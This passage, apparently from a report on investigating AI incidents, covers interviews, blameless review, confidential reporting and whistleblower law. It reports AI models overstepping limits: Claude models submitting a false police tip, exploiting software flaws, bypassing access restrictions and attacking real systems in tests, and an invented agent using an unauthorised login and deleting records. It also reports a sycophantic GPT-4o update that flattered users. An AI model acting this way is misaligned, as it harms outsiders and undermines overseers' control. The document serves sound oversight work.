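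Governments have begun to expect outside auditors too. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic says includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge's effect will depend on the contracts, especially on whether auditors may choose whom to interview and may publish without the company's consent.

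## Interviews in reviews of AI incidents

In an incident review, interviewers try to find out how one event happened, whereas METR and the other outside reviewers mostly ask how risky a company's models are in general. Incident interviewers can usually check answers against logs, which people who run staff surveys can rarely do. But everyone interviewed already knows that the event ended badly, and some may fear for their jobs.

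### From first accounts to causes

The travel firm's deleted records show how a review can combine several partial accounts. The reviewer's first job is to preserve the logs. For an AI agent, along with the list of its actions, the reviewer needs to save the exact version of the model, the agent's instructions, the logins it could use and the screen on which the operator approved its requests, because the company may change any of these within days.

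Next, he takes a first account from each person separately, before they read the logs or talk to each other, using the techniques of the cognitive interview. He then builds a timeline that keeps the records apart from what people say:

| When | Records | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Five weeks before | The agent continues under a backup program's login | Engineer: it looked like an old shared login, so she told nobody |
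| Release day | No access review on file | Manager: the release followed the usual process |
| Tuesday | The agent tells a customer she does not exist | User: she must have mistyped her name |
| Thursday night | The operator approves a request to "consolidate" records | Operator: he can't remember it |

When the reviewer compares the columns, two rows don't fit. The user's booking was missing on Tuesday, but the agent didn't delete the records until Thursday. He checks the chat log and sees that the user spelled her name correctly. He then searches further back and finds that the agent had deleted 40 customers in a smaller merge on Monday. Nobody had noticed that merge, so everyone had been investigating the second deletion.

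Raising the manager's contradiction takes more tact. The interviewer can give him a chance to correct himself by asking, "I can't find the access review for this release. How did it work that week?" Saying "You lied about the access review" would probably end the conversation.

Finally, the reviewer publishes the causes in a form that somebody can act on. "Engineers who remember the old shared login dismiss this warning" is more useful than "The engineer made a mistake", because the company can learn from it whom to retrain and what to look for. The reviewer should also say whether each failure was a failure to *ask*, *tell* or *act*. Nobody asked the operators how they coped with sixty requests a night, and the manager knew about the missing review but didn't tell anyone. If the engineer had warned her team lead and he had shortened the warning to "mitigated", the company would have failed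 to act on it. A new reporting form might help with a failure to tell, but not with a failure to act.

### Blameless review and its limits

A blameless review looks for causes in the system of work and does not punish honest error. John Allspaw made the case for it to software engineers in 2012, when he worked at the online marketplace Etsy. An engineer who expects punishment will leave out the details that explain the failure, so the company can't prevent the next one. The reviewer therefore asks why an action made sense at the time to the person who took it.

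The main objection is that this can shield negligence. The manager knew that the release had skipped a check. If the review records only that "the process permitted early release", he and the colleagues who did their checks learn that skipping them has no consequences. The 6,000 customers might reasonably feel that the company had excused its own failure.

Supporters of "just culture", an approach associated with the psychologist James Reason, reply that a company can protect honest error without protecting everything. David Marx, who brought the idea to American hospitals, argued for supporting people who make honest errors, coaching those who have drifted into a shortcut and no longer notice the risk, and disciplining those who consciously disregard a serious and unjustifiable risk. The engineer probably made an honest error, and the operator probably drifted into a shortcut. The manager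 may deserve discipline, depending on what he knew about the danger.

Reason also recommended a substitution test, in which reviewers consider whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same position. Any operator facing sixty one-line summaries would probably have approved the fatal one, so replacing the operator who did would achieve little.

The line is hard to draw in practice. The outcome affects the judgement, since the manager's boss might have praised the same early release as initiative if it had gone well. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that who draws the line matters more than where they draw it. An employee also can't know in advance which side of the line an honest account will put her on, so the promise of protection is worth less to her. The best a company can do is probably to give fact-finding and discipline to different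 people, and to say beforehand that the protection doesn't cover lying to the reviewer.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated. Its inquiries are about as close as the law comes to blameless review, because it can compel people to testify but can't punish them, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

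Vasquez told the NTSB's investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display and had not used either of her phones until after the crash. But Hulu's records showed that a talent show had been streaming on her phone, and the car's inward-facing camera had recorded her looking down for about a third of the drive. She might have faced prison if she had answered candidly. Without the records, her account could have misled the investigators.

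The car's data showed that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The data and video could not show why Uber had failed to notice an operator looking away so often, so the NTSB also examined how the company supervised its operators. It found that Uber could have reviewed the footage from the cars but rarely did. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and it had no dedicated safety manager. In its final report, in 2019, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

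Uber's main failure here was that it seldom checked the footage it already had, so nobody can now establish how many other operators watched their phones. It may also have failed to act on a warning. In December 2018, the news site The Information reported that Robbie Miller, an Uber operations manager, had emailed executives five days before the crash about frequent collisions and poorly vetted operators. Five days was short notice, but Uber could have paused its tests in an afternoon.

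Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. Future witnesses will almost certainly notice this difference, whatever a safety agency promises them about blame.

### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise later explained that the car moved because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit, saying that the company had not disclosed the dragging.

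Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, some more than once, and collected more than 205,000 documents. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, reconstructs 3 October almost hour by hour:

| Time | Inside Cruise | What Cruise told others |
|---|---|---|
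| 12.53 a.m. | Apparently nobody away from the scene knows about the dragging | A press statement leaves it out |
| 2.14 a.m. | The full 45-second video is ready, but nobody gets an alert | |
| 3.45 a.m. | A systems director describes the dragging in a chat channel with 77 members | |
| From 6 a.m. | A meeting of more than 100 people discusses it, then senior leaders do | Leaders decide not to correct the press statement |
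| 10.30 a.m. | | The national road safety regulator, NHTSA, sees a faltering video, and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11.30 a.m. | | The DMV meeting goes much the same way |
| 1.40 p.m. | | NHTSA receives the full video |
| 2.37 p.m. | | A written report to NHTSA omits the dragging |

Most of this comes from chat messages and meeting notes, but the interviews helped to explain it. One person recalled that leaders kept the press statement because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Several described a plan to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The paralegal who drafted the written report said he hadn't known about the dragging. Others repeated second-hand remarks that a colleague had been relieved when the DMV didn't notice it. Cruise's staff had mainly failed to tell regulators about the dragging, and relied on them to ask about something they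 may not have been able to see.

The interviews did not settle which version of the video the DMV saw. DMV officials said the footage ended at the car's first stop. One Cruise participant remembered it the same way, but the others said they had played the full version. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded, on the weight of the evidence, that Cruise had played the full version, but thought connection problems had probably kept the officials from seeing the dragging. The firm did not interview the officials because its review was internal.

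The fact that most witnesses agreed is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company's licence was at stake and the witnesses had been comparing memories for weeks. In one chat after the DMV meeting, they discussed whether they had mentioned a person. An executive asked, "does everyone remember that the same as me", and the presenter replied, "I do". People in the experiment described details that only their partner had seen, which is a reason not to count witnesses who have compared memories as separate sources. Written accounts taken on the afternoon of 3 October would have been much stronger evidence.

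The lawyers could not interview some witnesses. Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff on 14 December, during the review, and the lawyers learned only afterwards of two remote operators who had been monitoring the car on the night of the incident. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply. A Cruise employee had questioned the remote team on 10 and 12 October, and the notes survived. According to the notes, one operator saw and heard "the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. The lawyers also couldn't interview four contractors who had been at the scene. The lawyers did not think any of the missing interviews were essential, but they reported the gaps, which many reviews don't.

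*On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that Quinn's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's, even though Cruise told NHTSA in its 30-day report that its car had dragged a pedestrian only because GM urged it to. GM was a client of the law firm that wrote the report. Smith also criticises the heavy redactions in the attached engineering analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car.

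Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It argued that people hiding the dragging would be unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video the same day. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened their own investigations by the time the report came out. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The lawyers' chronology is still very useful, but their conclusion about intent deserves less weight because they were judging their own clients.

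### The testers who thought the model felt off

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The software developer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good review of a technical outage.

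In that second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that it launched the update even though some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before release had said that this one "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

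Testers had told OpenAI that the model seemed "off", and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although staff had discussed that risk for some time. A short interview might have clarified what the testers meant. The interviewer could have asked each tester to find the reply that bothered them and describe what they had expected instead. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and five replies that all praised a bad idea would have given the company something to test for before the launch.

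The numbers that outweighed the testers' judgement were also flawed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on them, so the good result was weak evidence against the testers.

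Still, one case can't show how much weight to give such unease. The newsletter Interconnects AI points out that odd models are common, that testers can talk themselves into either opinion, and that a company may have hundreds of other signals to consider. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Then:

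chance of a fault, given unease = (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 12%

Cancelling every such release would be wasteful, but a 12% chance easily justifies another day of questions. To find the real percentages, OpenAI would need to record testers' opinions of every update, including those that turned out well. It has since said that it will block launches based on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

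OpenAI wrote this account about itself, and it describes no interviews. It doesn't say how many testers were uneasy, quote their original comments or name whoever made the decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects remarks that staff made elsewhere. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. OpenAI's account mentions changing those instructions as a remedy but doesn't list them among the causes. An outside reviewer would have asked McLaughlin about this discrepancy.

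### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had tasked the model with inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). This was 81 days after the model filled in the form and two days before Anthropic published its findings. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) covers the police's complaint about the delay.

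A delay like this can include two different failures. The company may fail to look or ask, and so take weeks to discover what its model did. It may then wait before telling the people affected. A review should therefore give the date of discovery as well as the dates of the event and the notice.

The police searched their tip records and found that the website had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's own logs could not show this. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal, but in Philadelphia that was partly because a spam filter Anthropic did not run had stopped the message.

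Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases by what Claude did. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for internal evaluations.

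Reviewers need interviews to learn why a test allowed a model's actions, because a list of the actions doesn't include the reasons. Somebody decided to let a model choose its own tasks on live websites. Only the people involved can say whether they expected the model to stop before submitting a form, thought another team had blocked submissions, or never considered the question. Each answer would call for a different remedy.

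Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Transcripts of the model's actions can't show what each side had understood, so an interviewer would need to ask Anthropic and the partner separately what they thought "no internet access" meant and who was supposed to check it.

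In another case, two organisations reviewed the same incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI published an independent report alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had trained the model, so each had a reason to emphasise the other's part. Because both reviews were published, readers can compare them for differences.

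### The model's own explanation

An AI agent often leaves a written explanation of its actions, and a reviewer can ask it for another afterwards, but neither counts as testimony. The reasoning in the log records the text the model produced at the time, which may not reflect what caused the action. An explanation written the next day is even weaker evidence, because the model may be working only from the log the reviewer gave it. If the travel firm's agent had written that the backup login was "the approved method", the reviewer would check whether anyone had approved it.

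He can also rerun the event with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human witness. In the break-ins, the test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation, so a mistaken belief seemed an obvious explanation. Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked, so the belief may have contributed but can't be the whole explanation.

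### Proposals for investigating agents

All of these reviews began after something had gone wrong. None compares its case with similar projects where staff had the same worries and nothing happened, or where reviewers skipped the interviews. They can show how a warning got lost in one company, but not how often warnings get lost or whether interviewing prevents the next incident. Companies also choose most of what they publish. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune, and Anthropic published its four categories in October. Readers can't tell from those numbers which company has more incidents, because the one that looks harder will find more.

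In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a framework for investigating incidents involving AI agents. They sort causes into three groups: the system, such as its training data; its context, such as hidden instructions on a webpage; and the agent's "cognitive" errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They want developers and the firms that deploy agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. These records would include sensitive material that public incident databases lack, such as the agent's written reasoning and browsing history.

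The framework concentrates on records, but investigators also need accounts from witnesses. An investigator can't tell whether an agent misunderstood a request without knowing what the user meant, and the log contains only what the user typed.

After the break-ins of 2026, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor suggested that AI companies collaborate on investigating incidents and agree on industry-wide safety standards. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports this as something they could do before governments regulate them. A shared body could collect near misses as well as disasters, which would begin to supply the missing comparison. It could also interview people on both sides of a contract. For an incident involving an agent, its list of witnesses might look like this:

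| Witness | What the logs can't show |
|---|---|
| The person who designed the task | What they expected the agent to do when it met a form or a locked door |
| The testing partner | Which safeguards they thought the developer was providing |
| The operator who approved the action | What they believed they were approving |
| Staff who tried the model before release | Which replies bothered them, and whom they told |
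| The user | What they meant by the request |
| The outsider affected | What happened at their end, and when they found out |

A shared body that reviews AI incidents should publish how many people it asked to interview, how many refused, and any conflicts between accounts that it could not resolve. Unless a government gave it the power to compel testimony, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has, it would have to rely on volunteers. An engineer would have to agree to tell a panel that might include her employer's competitors what her team had missed.

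## Confidential reporting and protection from reprisal

American pilots have reported their own mistakes to an outside body since 1976. The arrangement grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that investigators then learned a crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned pilots at other airlines.

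### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can fine or suspend them, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, aviation workers had misgivings about reporting to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no say over licences, to collect the reports. This programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

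FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles confidential safety reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others involved in a flight write their accounts on a form with a strip for their name and contact details. NASA's analysts read each account and can contact the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They also delete anything in the account that could identify the reporter or anyone else. NASA promptly tells the FAA about urgent hazards, without giving names. It bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

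A report is therefore confidential when it arrives and becomes anonymous once the strip is returned. This leaves time to ask the reporter follow-up questions, which an anonymous survey doesn't allow.

The returned strip also proves that the pilot filed a report, which can save her licence. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record that she broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was accidental, the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years, and she can prove that she reported the event to NASA within 10 days. A pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it promptly. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence, and NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

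In the invented case, the engineer would probably qualify for this kind of protection, and the manager, who skipped the access review on purpose, would not. But an AI company can't simply copy the scheme, which relies on the FAA's ability to waive penalties. No agency licenses AI engineers, and the engineer mostly fears her employer, so an AI version would have to bind the companies.

### What a collection of reports can measure

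The FAA acknowledges that most reports in the ASRS database are not investigated and that some reporters may play down their own part in a violation. It also notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report:

number of reports = number of events × share of events that people report

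Two hundred reports could come from 2,000 events, of which people reported 10%, or from 400, of which they reported half. If the number of reports doubles next year, flying may have become more dangerous, or more pilots may have heard of the reporting scheme. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends, but considers them very effective for finding hazards. A single report of a confusing instruction is enough reason to review that instruction.

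### How much hospital staff leave out

Unlike ASRS, hospitals can estimate what share of harmful events gets reported, because a patient's chart often shows harm even if nobody reported it. Researchers review a sample of charts, list the harmful events and check which of them are in the hospital's incident reports. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) did this in the Netherlands, and *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell, 2007) did it in England. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), did it for Medicare, the public insurance that covers mostly older people.

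| Hospitals and year of treatment | Harm that reviewers found | Share in staff reports |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Dutch hospitals, 2004 | 498 events | 2% |
| One large English hospital, 2004 | 110 admissions with harm | 5% |
| US hospitals, 2008 | Events in a national sample of Medicare patients | 14% |

The studies defined and counted harm differently, so the table doesn't show that American staff are more forthcoming. The Dutch figure may also be slightly too low, because the researchers couldn't match reports that were anonymous or named no patient. All three studies still suggest that staff reports miss the great majority of harm. PSNet (2012) notes that the American staff had reported none of the "never events", which are serious events that should never happen in a hospital.

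Fear may not be the main reason. In the 2012 American report, 61% of all the harmful events were ones that staff hadn't seen as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. These explanations came from hospital administrators, who might rather say that their staff misunderstood the rules than that they were afraid. But the inspector general found a similar problem again in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, and often traced it to narrow definitions of harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the details: hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events, and in nearly half of the missed cases staff did not consider the event to be harm. (That study counted other monitoring systems as well as staff reports, so its lower miss rate doesn't mean that staff had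 started reporting more.)

The engineer would probably have stayed silent for the same reason. Ten days after her test run, she still thought the agent had used an old shared login. A promise of immunity would have made no difference to her, but a list of reportable events that included "an agent used a login that nobody gave it" might have prompted her to report it.

Chart reviewers miss incidents too. Of the 324 incidents that Sari and colleagues counted, with or without harm, 21 appeared only in staff reports. The overlap between the two sources gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. The reviewers found 303 incidents, and staff had reported 33 of those, or about 11%. If staff also reported 11% of the incidents that the reviewers missed, then the 54 incidents they reported were 11% of a total of nearly 500. The real number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents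 are more likely to appear in both the chart and a report. An AI company could make the same estimate by comparing staff reports with a random sample of its agents' logs.

### Hiding real complaints among false ones

Removing names from complaints doesn't help if the person complained about can guess who complained. Suppose a team lead tells an engineer that if the team is audited, he will blame her and block her promotion. If the company audits teams only after a complaint, he will take an audit as a sign that she complained, even if he never sees the complaint itself. So she keeps quiet, no audit happens, and he never has to carry out his threat.

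*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this situation mathematically and concludes that an organisation which responds too closely to complaints will stop receiving them. The organisation has to make the link between complaints and its responses less clear, for example by also auditing some teams that nobody complained about, so that an audit no longer proves that the engineer spoke up.

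Survey software can automatically obscure the link between a person's answer and the recorded one. In a method known as hard garbling, the software records every "yes" as a "yes" but switches a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". Unlike in randomized response, the software adds the noise, so people only have to answer.

Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether their manager has discouraged them from recording a safety concern. 100 of them say "yes", and the software switches 20% of the other 900 answers:

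recorded complaints = 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 280, or 28%

share who really complained = (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 10%

chance that a recorded complaint is genuine = 100 ÷ 280 ≈ 36%

The company learns exactly how common complaints are, but if anyone looks up the engineer's answer and finds a "yes", it is more likely than not a switched "no". The formula recovers how many people originally answered "yes", which may still be too low because some people may deny what happened even with this protection.

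This protection leaves the company not knowing which complaints to believe. In VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), four economists who tested the method suggest responding to a recorded complaint with a mild measure, such as training for the manager or a more thorough yearly review. Firing anyone would require a separate investigation.

Small companies can reduce the noise by switching a fixed number of answers instead of deciding at random whether to switch each one. With 20 staff and 2 real complaints, switching answers independently gives an estimate that is typically off by about 11 percentage points. If the software instead picks exactly 4 people at random and records a "yes" for each, whatever they say, the error falls to about 3 points. But this protects people less, because if everyone knows that the software picked 4 people and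 there are 6 recorded complaints, at least 2 must be real.

### The test in two garment factories

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2024), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tried the method on 2,245 workers at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. About 80% of the workers were women, and more than 90% of the managers were men. Interviewers from a university institute phoned the workers and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The interviewers told everyone that senior management would see the overall results.

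The researchers randomly assigned workers to a direct question or to a version that recorded 20% of "no" answers as "yes". They also varied whether the interviewer spent time building rapport and whether she asked for the worker's team and supervisor. They told workers in the second group that at least one answer in five would be recorded as "yes", so nobody who complained would be the only one recorded as doing so.

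| Supervisor's behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Reported with switching, after correction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 14.4% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.9% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 6.6% | 271% |

The percentage increases, from a later summary by Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025), look very large partly because so few workers complained when asked directly. The gain in each row was 4 to 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

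Neither rapport nor leaving out the questions about teams reliably increased reporting. In an earlier draft, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) found that leaving out those questions nearly quadrupled reports of physical harassment. In the later figures, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance, which is a reason for some caution about the other results too.

The researchers had no independent record of who had been harassed, so they assumed that nobody complained falsely. In Uganda, the methods that produced more admissions of tax evasion also produced more false ones. That risk seems smaller here because workers did not have to understand instructions about a coin. But the script for the switching group also included an assurance that answers were "fully protected", which the script for the direct question did not. Some of the increase in reports may have come from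 that reassurance. The researchers also ran the survey only once, and Boudreau and colleagues warn that if a company used the method permanently, managers might retaliate more harshly and workers might start falsely accusing managers.

For AI companies, the bigger limitation is that the method only works for yes/no answers. Although a computer can invent a "yes", it can't invent a believable, detailed account of an incident, such as an agent taking a backup program's login. A company could use switching to find out how many staff feel under pressure to keep quiet, but it would need something more like ASRS to learn what they are keeping quiet about.

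Another idea is to hold each complaint in escrow and release it only when a second person makes a similar one. In the Bangladeshi factories, this would have missed most cases. Of the teams where at least one worker reported harassment, only 8% to 17% had a second worker who did, depending on the type of harassment. It also would not have helped the engineer, who was the only witness to her test run.

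### From gag clauses to whistleblower law

Staff at AI companies have had less protection than pilots. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms that month and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar staff from criticizing the company over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because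 it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the models trained with the most computing power from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The act also bans contracts that would prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation.

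SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the engineer. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and she builds agents. It also covers only dangers that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The loss of 6,000 customer records is far below that threshold. The act doesn't protect anyone for talking to a journalist. Other state laws might help her if she reported something illegal.

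SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also require large developers to report serious incidents to the state:

| | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | What it offers an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | Hazards and near misses | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | Removal of the name; waiver of FAA penalties |
| SB 53 | The company | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Protection from retaliation, for some safety staff |
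| RAISE Act | The company | Safety incidents | 72 hours | No protection of its own; New York's general whistleblower law applies |

SB 53's critical incidents mostly involve deaths or injuries, but they also include a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The engineer's agent misbehaved during a test and injured nobody, so her company would probably not have had to report it. Neither state has an equivalent of ASRS for near misses like hers.

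Making reports compulsory doesn't guarantee that companies will send them. HHS OIG found that American hospitals reported 5 of the 15 harmful events that they had recorded in their own systems and were required to report to the authorities. The sample is small, but the hospitals already knew about these events.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, protect people who report serious dangers even if those dangers break no law, and stop employers from making staff sign those rights away. It would address the letter's main complaint more directly than SB 53 does.

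### Anonymous sources

Staff who don't trust any official channel can talk to an outsider who promises not to name them. In March 2024, the consulting firm Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department, based on conversations with more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI companies. One insider described their lab as lax about safety and unwilling to slow down. Another thought their lab's containment measures were inadequate. Some privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" that year at between 4% and 20%. Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened in 2024, but this is little help in judging whose estimate was best, because all of them had thought an incident unlikely.

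Later accounts have been more specific. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, an unnamed source told Axios there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

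This was valuable news. A staff survey that asks whether a model could replace a junior researcher would not have revealed an argument about whether to release the next model at all. But the word "many" is much harder to support than the existence of the argument. Suppose that 25 worried employees spoke to Mills, and that the two companies have 5,000 staff who know enough to judge. The share who are worried then depends almost entirely on how likely a worried person is to talk to a reporter:

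| Chance that a worried employee talks | Implied share of staff who are worried |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% |

Nobody knows which row is right. An employee could lose her job for speaking to a reporter, which suggests one of the lower rows. But reporters look for worried people, and a contented engineer has little reason to call one. Having 50 sources wouldn't settle the matter, because it would only double every figure in the right-hand column. The sources may also have influenced each other's views in the same chat channels, and people "familiar with the internal debates" may not all be employees.

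A named source is easier to assess than an anonymous one. In September 2026 Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Readers know where he worked and that he had left, and his former colleagues can contradict him. But he was generalising from the people he knew, and those who confide in a worried colleague may be more worried than other employees.

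A company could test his claim by asking the question of a random sample of its staff at each level of seniority. Nobody appears to have published such a survey, either on how worried AI company staff are or on whether they feel able to speak up. The survey would not need to be large. If 400 randomly chosen employees answered honestly whether they thought the company's strongest internal model was too dangerous to release, and the software changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes", the estimated share of staff who thought so would usually be within about 6 percentage points of the true share.

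## Accounts from users and front-line operators

When the agent told the travel firm's customer that no such customer existed, the AI company's log recorded a polite reply about a name missing from the database. Only the customer knew that she had a booking, so the log alone could not show that the agent was wrong. Users know whether an answer was true, what they meant by the question and what they did next, and operators know which warnings they have learned to ignore.

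Automatic records can also miss whole events. When NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla generally received crash data only when an airbag or similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in about 18% of police-reported crashes. After a milder crash, Tesla may need the driver to tell it that Autopilot was on.

### Why users keep quiet

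One customer didn't report an error because she thought she had mistyped her name. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathers reports of AI misbehaviour from posts on X, warns that many users don't recognise such behaviour as worth mentioning. Others can't share their transcripts because they are confidential. The collection therefore leans towards dramatic failures reported by technically minded people who like to post.

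Users who do recognise an AI's mistake can't report it without admitting that they were using the AI. One person in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a computing student describes switching browser tabs when a professor came near.

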